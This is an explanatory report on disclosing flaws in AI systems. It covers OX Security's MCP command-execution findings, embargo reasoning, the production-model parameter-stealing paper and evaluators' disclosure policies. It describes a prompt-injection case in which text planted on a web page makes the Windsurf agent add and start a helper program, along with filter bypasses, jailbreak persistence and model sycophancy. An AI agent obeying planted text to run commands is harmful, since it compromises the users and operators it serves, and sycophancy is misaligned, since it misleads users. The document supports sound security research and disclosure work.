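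Some funders are trying to help maintainers handle security reports. The PHP Foundation (2026) created a security team in May 2026 to help projects with few or no active maintainers, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme in which security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. An individual finder can also help by checking for duplicates, sending one confirmed report at a time and offering to test the fix. The finder can then propose a disclosure deadline of 30 or 45 days and agree to extend it while the maintainer is making progress, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

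## What happens when a shared component behaves as designed and the products built on it are exposed?

When many products take the same behaviour from a shared component, and the component's owner says the behaviour is intended, each maintainer can protect only their own product and nobody has agreed to protect the rest. Four researchers at OX Security, which sells tools for finding software weaknesses, found this problem in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to start helper programs. They reported the behaviour to Anthropic, which created MCP, and to projects that depend on it, making more than 30 reports in all. They published their findings in April 2026.

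### Why the protocol starts programs

A helper program might search a company's files or query its database. A remote helper runs on another machine, and the agent contacts it over the web. A local helper runs on the same machine as the agent, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output ("stdio"), the text channels an operating system gives every program. MCP was originally designed for local helpers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the protocol. A single application, such as Claude Desktop, communicated with a process on the user's computer.

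The local helper isn't already running, so the agent has to start it. The agent reads a configuration entry that names a program and the options to pass to it, and hands both to one of MCP's official development kits, the libraries that developers build on. The kit then has the operating system run the program. Code from the TypeScript kit, reproduced by the security company Cantina, does this without a command shell. Skipping the shell blocks a common trick in which an attacker hides a second command in text that should be plain data, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can choose the program.

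On a laptop, the person who writes the entry usually owns the machine. The danger arises when a product runs on a server and lets users add their own helpers on a settings page. If the server accepts a local entry, the kit starts the named program there, with whatever access the product has. Anyone who can reach the page can then run commands on someone else's machine and read its stored keys, chat histories and databases. The program doesn't have to be a helper. If it doesn't support the protocol, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

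OX's researchers first saw this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, they initially blamed an adapter from LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, before tracing the behaviour to MCP's own code.

They later found it in many other products, which OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts into four groups. Some products let users, or even strangers, enter a local helper on a settings page. Others filtered the entries, but OX bypassed the filter. A few offered only remote helpers on the page, but their servers still accepted local ones. The last group consists of coding agents that can edit their own configuration. In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, text planted in a web page could make the agent add a helper, which started without the user clicking anything.

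### From the first report to publication

Accounts differ on when Anthropic first heard about this. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) dates the first contact to November 2025. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report, dates it to 7 January 2026.

The wider project probably began in November. Dumbris (2026), in *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior.'*, describes six months of work from that month, with reports to many projects. The CVE number for GPT Researcher also begins with 2025, which suggests that OX was reporting to individual projects before the new year. January is therefore the better date for the first report to Anthropic, though OX may have approached the company informally before then.

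Anthropic was handing over the protocol at about the same time. Late in 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project announced that Anthropic was donating MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that no single vendor would govern it. In April, OX still described Anthropic as MCP's maintainer. Anyone who finds a problem during a handover should report it both to the company and through the project's private reporting channel, because each may assume the other is responsible.

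Anthropic replied that starting a program is "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that it considers the design "a secure default", according to flyingpenguin. ITPro quotes a different reply, in which Anthropic rejects a report because the user has to approve a change to a file. That reason suits a coding agent, whose user approves its edits, but doesn't apply to a web server where the attacker fills in the entry. OX had reported both Claude Code and MCP to Anthropic, so ITPro has probably matched a reply about Claude Code to the MCP report. A finder with several open reports should record which report each reply answers.

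After OX's first report, Anthropic revised its security policy to recommend caution with stdio adapters and to say that developers are responsible for securing their own code, but it did not change the kits. OX says that it repeatedly recommended fixing the problem at its root, that it then told Anthropic it intended to publish, and that Anthropic did not object.

OX published on 15 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*. That was 98 days after the January report, longer than the usual 90-day deadline.

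### What happened to each product

OX's April announcement listed ten CVEs and marked three as patched. Its advisory covers more products and sometimes gives a different status. The table combines the two.

| Product | CVE | Status according to OX Security |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched in the April list, but the advisory names no fixed version |
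| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched on the company's own service; version 0.15.0 affected |
| Letta | None | Patched on the company's own service; all versions affected |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning to users from version 0.72.0, no fix |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Unclear: versions "later than 3.1.0" affected |
| LangFlow | None | All versions affected |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Versions up to 4.10.0 affected |
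| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported; versions 3.3.7 to 3.4.4 affected |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported; all versions affected |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported; version 4.3.1 affected |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported; version 0.3.1 affected |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Reported; all self-hosted versions affected |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported; all versions affected |

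The April list gives Jaaz and Bisheng the same number, CVE-2026-33224, and The Hacker News (2026) repeated the error. The advisory gives Jaaz CVE-2026-30616, which is almost certainly right, because it falls between the numbers for Windsurf and Langchain-Chatchat. A deployer who looked up Jaaz under the shared number would find a weakness in another company's product, which OX marks as patched, and might conclude that Jaaz was safe. The affected range for Flowise may also be wrong, since an advisory more often names the versions *before* a release. Deployers should check a product's own release notes and search the CVE catalogue by product name as well as by number.

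According to OX's advisory, DocsGPT and Letta protected their own customers by changing the services they run, but people who had installed the open-source versions on their own servers had no fixed release to move to.

OX ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, including Letta's. This proved the weakness was real, but it is a risky example to follow. Running commands on a company's live servers requires the company's consent. Letta and DocsGPT publish their source code, so a finder can confirm the problem on a private copy instead.

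### Four ways to respond

LiteLLM is a gateway that applications use to call many different models. Its maintainers limited the commands that an entry can start, although they could have replied that attackers needed an account and that logged-in users are trusted. This was the right decision, because a company that lets an employee use a gateway has not agreed to let that employee run programs on the machine that hosts it.

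The maintainers of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building agents, were slower to respond. OX reported the weakness on 11 January and wrote repeatedly until they acknowledged it on 18 March, 66 days later. Publication followed 28 days after that. OX found 915 LangFlow installations open to the internet, and any visitor could obtain a valid session without logging in. The operators who put LangFlow online bear some responsibility if it was designed for local use, but its makers also chose to hand out sessions without a login and could have changed that without Anthropic's help.

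Flowise had done what Anthropic asks of developers by accepting only certain programs and stripping special characters from the input. OX Security bypassed these checks in one step by using an option of a permitted program, and it got past Upsonic's similar list in the same way. These are the clearest vulnerabilities in the case because each product had set its own restrictions and OX bypassed them. Upsonic responded by warning its users, which helps honest users but doesn't stop an attacker.

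LangChain changed nothing. Its adapter passes the entry to the kit unmodified, and LangChain told OX that an application's author must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP is another library built on MCP, and its maintainers gave a similar answer, citing the MCP specification. Each reply is reasonable alone, but together they leave all the checking to the application's author, who may have read only the adapter's documentation and never looked at the kit beneath it.

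OX names 13 projects that rejected its reports, including MCP itself, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and an Nvidia toolkit. Some replied that their product exists to let users run code, some that they only supply a transport layer, and some that the code runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data, but says an attacker can still use the computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency. The company running the servers pays for that, though it is a much smaller problem than a stolen database.

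### Would one change at the root have protected everyone?

OX argues that developers cannot be relied on to guard against the behaviour, and that because it has a single source, a change there would protect every product at once.

The claim that the exposure has a single source is well supported. According to flyingpenguin, all ten official development kits start programs in this way, and the adapters above them add nothing. There is also good evidence that developers miss the danger. Before OX published, other researchers had independently reported the same mistake in five products, including Cursor and MCP Inspector, the protocol's own testing tool. People working on the protocol made this mistake, so ordinary web developers can too.

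OX's argument is weakest on the remedy. Its full report, as flyingpenguin summarises it, proposed four changes:

- run only programs described in a fixed manifest, in place of any command a user types
- block high-risk programs by default
- make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before an entry can vary
- require marketplaces to verify who publishes each helper

Flowise and Upsonic had already tried blocking programs that were not on a list of allowed names. OX got around both lists by using the options of an allowed program, so the same kind of list inside the kit would probably have failed too. A list that fixes each program together with its options would be much stronger. OX suggested a version of this to Anthropic, in which developers set up the commands and users only choose among them. But users could then no longer add their own helpers, which is the purpose of the settings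 page in several of these products. A manifest has the same limit, since its safety depends on the process that decides who may write one.

A "dangerous mode" setting would keep the feature and warn developers about it. It would help most in products such as DocsGPT and Letta, which offered only remote helpers but accepted local ones anyway, because their developers would have had to decide whether the public service should start programs. It would have done little for Windsurf, whose makers would presumably have switched the mode on because users of a code editor expect to add their own helpers.

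None of these changes would have worked "instantly", contrary to OX's claim. A new kit protects a product only after its maintainer adopts it and the deployers install the update. A kit that began refusing variable entries would also break products that use them safely. There is good reason to make a change at the root, because it would have made the mistake rarer in new products and easier to notice in old ones, but the reports to individual projects would still have been needed.

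### Is running the program simply what the component is for?

Anthropic's position starts from the purpose of the transport. Something has to start a local helper, and someone has to be able to specify which program to start. This is correct, and no change to the kits can remove that ability without also removing local helpers.

The next premise is that whoever writes the entry is already allowed to run programs on that machine, so an attacker who can write it gains nothing new. Model Context Protocol's security policy relies on this premise when it says that a malicious helper "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The premise is usually true on a laptop but false on a shared server, where the person filling in the form doesn't own the machine. But the product's developer created that situation by putting the form online.

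On Anthropic's account, developers must therefore control what reaches the kit. Ordinary practice supports this. Most programming languages have a function that starts another program, and when a website passes strangers' text to it, researchers report the website rather than the language. The comparison is inexact, though, because a developer who calls such a function knows what it does, while one who builds a page for connecting tools may think of the entry as connection settings. OX complains that nothing in the kit warns the developer otherwise.

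Anthropic's phrase "a secure default" goes further than "expected", and the evidence for it is weaker. The default is secure for the use that MCP's designers had in mind, where a developer writes one fixed program into the code, but it gives no protection when a developer copies the standard configuration format into a web form, which has become common.

Anthropic has the better argument about classification. The kit does what its documentation promises, so a CVE against it would be hard to justify. But OX has the better argument about the default. Anthropic should add a warning or a safer setting, since either would take little work compared with the repairs that downstream projects have had to make.

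### Who gains, and how large the problem is

OX profits from alarm about this behaviour. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which announced the findings, also tells readers that OX's products now detect the pattern and promotes a webinar on "Anthropic's MCP Failure". The flyingpenguin post is even harsher about Anthropic and recommends a competing tool that its author wrote. But the criticism does not come only from people with something to sell. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the research exposed "a shocking gap" and that OX was right to publish. Anthropic also has an interest in leaving the kits as they are, since a change would take work and could look like an admission of fault.

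These interests are a reason to check the totals, though they do not undermine the individual findings, several of which maintainers accepted and fixed. OX's headline figure is more than 150 million downloads. flyingpenguin breaks this down into 73 million for MCP's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. Installing FastMCP also installs the kit, so the total counts some installations twice. Automated systems also download packages repeatedly, and most programs that use the kit never let a stranger write an entry. The figure measures how widely people use the code, but it is a poor guide to how many of them are exposed.

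OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. Penligent's *MCP STDIO RCE, The Agent Execution Boundary Failed* warns that the estimate does not mean an attacker could reach 200,000 servers today. A finder who publishes such numbers should put the confirmed count in the headline and explain how they made the estimate.

### What the protocol's stewards have changed since

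MCP's contributors had recognised part of the problem before OX did. Their rule for one-click installation, set out in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), dates from July 2025 and is now final. It requires the user's consent and a warning that the command may be dangerous. Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic, conceded that users may still approve malicious commands. The rule is useful on a laptop, but on a public server the attacker is the one who sees the warning and approves the command.

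The project's security policy now explains the trust boundary and warns that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Reports that one side of a local connection can crash or stall the other are out of scope unless someone can reach the same code through a remote connection. Injection bugs in the kits also count as vulnerabilities. When someone reports a fault in one kit, its maintainers check whether the others have it too and try to release the fixes together, so the finder no longer has to report it for each kit separately.

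On 13 June 2026 the Model Context Protocol project set up a security group, led by two Anthropic employees. Under the project's *Security Charter*, the group's remit includes isolating local helpers, checking what a product is about to start, and helping people who find a problem but cannot reach the right maintainer. The charter lists disclosure for the development kits as "in progress" and supply chain integrity as an open topic that nobody has yet taken on.

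On 28 July the protocol had its largest revision since launch. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists changes to sessions, authorisation, error codes and more, but none to how a kit starts a local program. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves the job of enforcing security further towards developers and the machines that run MCP. Changing the default is also becoming harder, because each new product that relies on variable entries is one more that a stricter kit could break. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers now download the kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year.

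### One finding, several reports

The case supports splitting a finding like this into a design report for the owner of the shared component and a separate vulnerability report for each product in which an attacker crosses a boundary.

The design report should accept that the component works as documented, ask for a safer default, a warning or clearer documentation, and cite the downstream cases as evidence. OX had limited success this way when Anthropic added a caution to its policy, though it rejected the word "vulnerability". A finder who insists on calling the behaviour a vulnerability gives the owner an easy reason to close the report.

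Each vulnerability report should cover one product and state who can submit an entry, which machine runs it, and what the submitter gains. It should also propose a change the maintainer can make alone, such as refusing local helpers on a public server, offering a fixed set of them, or running them in a sandbox that holds no keys. The report should not rest on the claim that MCP is vulnerable, since the maintainer can reply, as FastMCP did, that the specification calls for this behaviour.

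Separate CVEs for the exposed products are more useful to deployers than a single CVE against the kit. Deployers can see from them which products are dangerous and, if the maintainer has fixed the problem, which version is safe. A single CVE would be simpler, but automated scanners would flag every product that contains the kit, including those that only ever start one fixed program, and there would be no patched version of the kit to install.

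The finder should write to the makers of the exposed products without waiting for the argument over the shared component's design to finish. OX reported to LangFlow four days after its January report to Anthropic, and LiteLLM fixed its product while Anthropic was still declining to change the kits.

The split fails where a product makes the same choice as the component. Except for Windsurf, the coding agents OX tested require at least one click. Their makers treat that click as consent, as Anthropic did with TrustFall, and a separate report to each maker produced the same answer as the report to Anthropic.

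Private reporting also cannot reach everyone. OX counted more than 200 affected open-source projects and made just over 30 reports, so most maintainers can only have learned of the problem from the publication. Those reports took four researchers about six months. A lone finder could realistically write only to the component's owner and the maintainers of the few most widely used products.

Splitting a finding can also hide its common cause, because each maintainer sees only one modest bug. The five earlier reports of this mistake led to five separate CVEs and no change to the kits. OX, quoted in The Hacker News, objects that leaving the problem to individual developers "does not transfer the risk. It just obscures who created it." Every vulnerability report should therefore name the shared component and link to the design report once that is public.

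The split applies only if the component does what its documentation says. If a kit started a program that the entry had not named, the fault would be in the kit, and the finder should report it to the kit's maintainers as an ordinary vulnerability.

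## Should the vendor be warned before a finding about intended behaviour is published?

OX Security's researchers reported their finding to Anthropic in January and waited 98 days to publish it. LiteLLM's maintainers fixed their product in that time, so the wait helped LiteLLM's users. Anthropic added a caution to its security policy but did not change the development kits, and developers who built on the kits went three months without a public warning.

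A finder can give the vendor notice, which means telling it what they will publish and on what date, or agree to an embargo, which adds a promise to stay silent while the vendor works on a fix. A few days' notice does users little harm, but an embargo of two or three months can do them a lot, so it needs a better justification.

### Three premises behind an embargo

The argument for an embargo has three premises:

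1. A fix exists, or the vendor can make one.
2. The vendor will release it before the embargo ends.
3. Secrecy protects people in the meantime.

Most reports of ordinary software bugs satisfy all three. Reports about intended behaviour often fail at least one.

When the behaviour comes from the model itself, it can be hard to tell whether a fix exists. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Google says that such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Tests at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, support a middle position. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking some models took ten minutes at first and, six months later,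 seven hours, but that testers still broke every system. A fix for a jailbreak therefore tends to make the attack harder without ending it, but is still worth waiting for if it stops casual abusers.

A finder has less reason to wait before publishing a finding about sycophancy, because no single known change would remove it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, observes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that training a model to behave differently often changes it only shallowly. But Mindgard acknowledges in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that weaknesses in AI systems frequently need something other than a software patch. Even without a patch to propose, a finder may be able to ask the vendor for a clearer warning or a safer default, and can reasonably wait a few weeks for it.

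A vendor may also be able to fix the behaviour but not want to. Claude Code's trust prompt could name the helper programs that Claude Code is about to start, as Gemini CLI's does, but Anthropic declined the TrustFall report. Once a vendor has refused, nobody is working on a fix, and further silence only keeps users uninformed. Google Project Zero publishes immediately in that situation. Refusals are sometimes mistaken, as Anthropic's reversal over the Files API showed, so before publishing, the finder should make sure someone at the company has understood the finding. If the vendor says it is redesigning the feature, the finder can ask for a release date and wait until then.

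Secrecy protects people when attackers would gain more from the finding than everyone else. A universal jailbreak gives attackers a working method, while the people it endangers mostly don't use the model and could do nothing with the information. Sycophancy involves no attacker, and a user who knows about it can give the model's praise less weight or get a second opinion. TrustFall is harder to judge, because attackers can learn what to plant from the same description that developers need to learn what to avoid. If the vendor has already documented the behaviour, attackers can read about it, so an embargo hides little from them.

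Sometimes secrecy protects people even when no fix is coming. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot patch the copies already in use, and Davies found these models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. For such models, a 60-day embargo would only postpone the harm. It would be better to announce soon that the weakness exists and never publish the method.

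### Features that vendors changed after a private report

Vendors sometimes change a feature that works as they intended. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that a paying customer could learn part of a commercial model's secret parameters by asking it ordinary questions.

A language model finishes each step by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a large fixed matrix, which gives one score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries while the list has only one or two thousand, so the scores can vary in only as many independent directions as the list has numbers. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can count those directions and learn the size of the list, which companies often keep secret. With more calculation, they can also recover the matrix, apart from an ambiguity that outputs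 alone cannot resolve.

The companies didn't give customers complete sets of scores. OpenAI's interface returned scores for only the few most likely words, but let customers raise or lower the chance of any word. Both features had legitimate uses, and neither was faulty. The researchers combined them to reconstruct the complete scores. For under $20, they recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They estimated that recovering the matrix of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000.

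The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting parameters from its models, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. Before publishing, they told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, as well as several others in case a variant worked on them. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. At OpenAI's request, the researchers left gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension out of the paper.

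All three premises were true here. The companies could restrict the combination of features, they had good reason to do so quickly, and customers lost nothing by hearing later. But the attack harmed the vendors themselves by taking their trade secrets. Sycophancy harms users and may even be good for business, so a finder should expect a slower response. The researchers also had unusual access, since several worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The case shows that a vendor may act on a finding even when the system works as built, but it is weak evidence of how a vendor would treat a stranger whose finding doesn't affect its own interests.

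### Transluce's disclosure policy

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, issued its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on 27 August 2026. The policy is useful because it has separate rules for findings that vendors are unlikely to patch. Transluce wants to warn developers early when that would reduce harm, but it also wants to stay free to publish and to hold developers to account, and these aims can conflict.

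The policy divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a weakness must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- it is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable
- malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and would gain meaningful help from it
- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

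This category covers most traditional software vulnerabilities. It also includes what Transluce calls a small minority of safeguard weaknesses. These are either tied to dangerous subjects, such as biological or offensive cyber capabilities, or broad enough to help with them, such as universal jailbreaks.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of telling the developer, though the two can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. The 60-day limit does not vary with severity. It is longer than the 30 or 45 days in Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy for flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software from 2027, and shorter than the 90 days that Google Project Zero still allows.

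Most of Transluce's findings are behavioural flaws. Its examples include sycophancy, manipulation, deception, hate speech, the sexual grooming of minors and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to notice that someone is testing it. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer first, and even whether to publish at all. It considers factors such as:

- whether a reasonable and specific fix exists, or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem
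- whether the provider is likely to fix it within a reasonable period of notice
- whether keeping it private during that period would help or harm public safety.

Transluce illustrates the last factor with a flaw whose publication would help consumers choose safer products without meaningfully helping malicious actors. The factors closely match the premises of the embargo argument. In effect, Transluce presumes that these premises hold for security vulnerabilities and checks each of them for everything else.

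A security vulnerability must be "widely agreed" to be undesirable, and that agreement can include people outside the company, so the vendor cannot reclassify a finding as a behavioural flaw just by replying that it is "by design". TrustFall would meet the conditions about harm and a feasible fix, but people could argue over whether the wider public agrees that the behaviour is undesirable. The category would make little difference once Anthropic had refused the report, because the 60 days are a maximum and the factors for behavioural flaws would also favour publishing.

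The condition about a fix is more awkward. If attackers could exploit a serious weakness that nobody knew how to fix, a literal reading of the definition would make it a behavioural flaw. The policy would then not presume that the developer should be told first, although attackers could do just as much damage as with a fixable weakness. Universal jailbreaks raise the same problem, because Transluce calls them security vulnerabilities but Google doubts that they can be fixed quickly. The public safety factor would probably make Transluce cautious anyway, but other evaluators who copy the policy should make danger to the public enough to trigger advance notice.

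### The exceptions

Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as specific details that help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. This applies especially to open-weight models, where nobody could feasibly patch the flaw. It may also give the developer more detail than it gives the public.

Transluce tries to give developers specific, reproducible examples, but may withhold some of the attack text so that it can check whether a fix works on cases the developer has not seen. A developer that received every example could block only those examples and leave the broader weakness in place. Transluce may also redact sensitive personal information.

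The most contentious exception is for developers that do not cooperate. Transluce may give no advance notice to a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has shown a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers well and spares Transluce from sending a warning that might prompt a lawsuit.

However, publishing an exploitable weakness before anyone can repair it harms the retaliating company's users, who have done nothing wrong. That harm is small for a sycophancy finding, so the exception is sensible there, but someone should still tell the company about a universal jailbreak. Longpre and Appel recommend that providers let evaluators submit reports anonymously, and an evaluator who fears retaliation could do so where a provider allows it. Transluce's exception is optional, so it permits warning the company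 this way.

The safe harbour condition could also affect more companies than Transluce may intend. Several vendors promise safe harbour for security research but exclude jailbreaks and model behaviour from the programmes that offer it. Transluce does not say whether such a policy counts as "reasonable" for someone who reports a behavioural flaw.

Finally, Transluce may test a system under a binding agreement that prevents it from following its own policy, in which case it promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. Transluce is open about this exception, but it means that the agreement matters more than the policy whenever a company grants special access. An evaluator can protect its freedom to publish only by negotiating the terms before it signs.

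### What the AEF-1 standard adds

Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum issued the standard in 2025. Its eight founding members include the research organisation RAND, Transluce itself, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

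Transluce says requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations. Two evaluators could meet this requirement with very different notice periods. The main benefit of a published policy is that vendors can know the rules before a finding exists, and outsiders can check whether the evaluator followed them. An evaluator that decides each case privately could give a friendly company more time than a hostile one without anyone noticing. Transluce's case-by-case approach to behavioural flaws leaves some of that risk in place. Transluce could reduce it by publishing, with each finding, how much notice it gave and how it answered its own three questions.

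Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that AEF-1 also calls for adequate access, computing power and time, and for "analytic autonomy", which includes control over how the evaluator presents the results. After receiving notice, a vendor can correct a draft without reducing that autonomy, but an evaluator who lets the vendor approve the draft gives some of it up. Adan and colleagues also cite earlier research into how researchers who depend on a company's resources avoid findings that might threaten their future access.

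### METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute

METR says it sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) one week before publication, "explicitly as a notice rather than a request for approval". It then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. For the report, the four companies had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed the companies' approval before it could publish.

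The companies had more influence earlier in the project. Each could redact non-public information about itself, and could withdraw silently until it approved such information for release. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and some of its judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is ordinary caution, but METR's account of its motives suggests that a vendor can influence a publication without objecting to a draft.

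METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) allows staff to comment on AI developers only on the basis of public information. An evaluator with a similar rule who notices a worrying behaviour in an unreleased model would usually have to wait for the public version, reproduce the behaviour there and report that result. The delay can be long, and the behaviour may have changed by then. Models that a company uses only internally may never have a public version to test.

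Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes "differential publishing", in which Apollo shares each project as widely as its risks allow. Every new project starts at the most private level, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to make the case. Apollo is cautious because its work could help bad actors, and could speed up AI progress without making AI proportionally safer. It keeps unclear cases private because publication cannot be undone.

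These norms govern how widely Apollo shares its work, and they set no notice period for vendors. The presumption of secrecy suits research on dangerous capabilities, but it would be a poor fit for sycophancy, where ordinary users need the information most and there is almost no risk of helping an attacker.

UK AISI usually works alongside the vendor, so the company learns of weaknesses during testing. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI in which its experts find vulnerabilities and help to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI says the institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. This arrangement is good for getting weaknesses repaired, but it has a drawback for the public, because the institute needs the companies' consent to continue the work.

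The institute has also supported public reporting. With Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it said bounty programmes for safeguard bypasses could help build a culture of responsible disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The two bodies warned that handling the reports could be expensive, and that a company needs good basic security first. Evaluators don't yet have a common rule from governments either. In July, NAAIMES (2026), the network through which nine national governments and the European Union coordinate AI testing, issued a best-practice document that excludes safeguard testing.

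### Reasons to give notice when no fix is coming

Notice can be useful even if all three premises of the embargo argument fail, because it lets the vendor point out mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating someone else's evaluation often reveals errors in how they ran it, surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording, or bias in the scoring. A finder who measured sycophancy with another model as the judge could easily have such a problem. The vendor may also know that it has withdrawn the version the finder tested. A wrong number is much easier to correct before publication than after newspapers have repeated it.

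A warning may also lead the vendor to reconsider whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. "By design" is sometimes the judgement of a triager who read the report for a few minutes, and a notice such as "we will publish this on Thursday, with your reason for declining it" is likely to reach someone more senior. If the company then accepts the finding as a vulnerability, the finder can agree to a short embargo, since a fix is now a realistic prospect.

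Warning the vendor first is also fairer. Publication may damage the company's reputation, and readers can better judge a dispute over intent if they can see the company's explanation.

A week's notice, rather than 60 days, is a reasonable default for a single behavioural finding, since one week was enough for factual edits to a METR report that covered four companies. The finder can extend it if the vendor identifies a specific error or commits to a change by a particular date. Before sending the notice, the finder should save complete, dated records of the tests in case the vendor changes the model before publication.

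### Reasons to publish at once

A short notice period can become a long one if the vendor asks for another week to consult its lawyers, then for a meeting, then for changes to the wording. A finder who has not set a publication date has no obvious point at which to refuse. This is a stronger reason to state the date in the first message than to give no notice.

Legal pressure is harder to manage. A vendor that hears first has time to threaten the finder, and a finder who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to choose whether to publish. Even without an agreement, some companies offer safe harbour only if they consent to publication. Such pressure can also backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a reminder of what happens when vendors overreach with legal threats or break good-faith commitments.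 A finder with a credible reason to expect a threat should get legal advice before notifying the vendor, and may reasonably decide not to notify it if the finding would not help an attacker.

Users also have a claim to the information. Someone who takes medical or financial worries to a chatbot would want to know that it tends to agree with them, and could then choose another product or ask their questions differently. If the vendor has decided to keep the behaviour, only users are left to reduce the harm, and each week of delay keeps them from doing so. The claim is weaker when the details wouldn't help users protect themselves, as with an explanation of how a universal jailbreak works.

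Immediate publication is easiest to defend when people are being harmed now, they can protect themselves, and the finding would not help attackers. A finder may also have good reason to publish immediately if the vendor has already rejected the report and explained why, because the vendor has had most of the benefits of notice. In other cases, giving the vendor a week's notice does users little harm and often improves the published report.

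### Comparing waiting with publishing

A simple calculation can show which facts matter most in a decision about an embargo. Let d be the length of the embargo in days. A is the extra harm per day that attackers would do if they knew about the finding, and U is the harm per day that users could avoid if they knew. The chance that the vendor releases a fix before publication is q. F is the later harm that only such a fix would prevent. The finder should wait if

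A × d + q × F > U × d.

The left side is the benefit of waiting. Attackers go d days without the information, and a fix might arrive in time that otherwise would not. The right side is the harm to users, who cannot protect themselves during those d days.

All the numbers in the table are invented. They use an arbitrary unit of harm and an embargo of 60 days.

| Finding | A | U | q | F | Waiting saves | Waiting costs | Better choice |
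|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 300 | Publish |
| Universal jailbreak | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 500 | 1,000 | 60 | Wait |
| Misleading trust prompt, before the vendor replies | 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 200 | 260 | 240 | Wait |
| Misleading trust prompt, after the vendor refuses | 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 200 | 130 | 240 | Publish |

Waiting is clearly worse for the sycophancy finding and clearly better for the jailbreak, even if q is far off. If the vendor were certain to fix the sycophancy within 60 days, waiting would prevent 20 units of harm but allow 300. If the vendor had no chance of fixing the jailbreak, waiting would still prevent 600 and allow only 60. In both cases the finder mainly needs to know whether attackers or users would make more use of the information.

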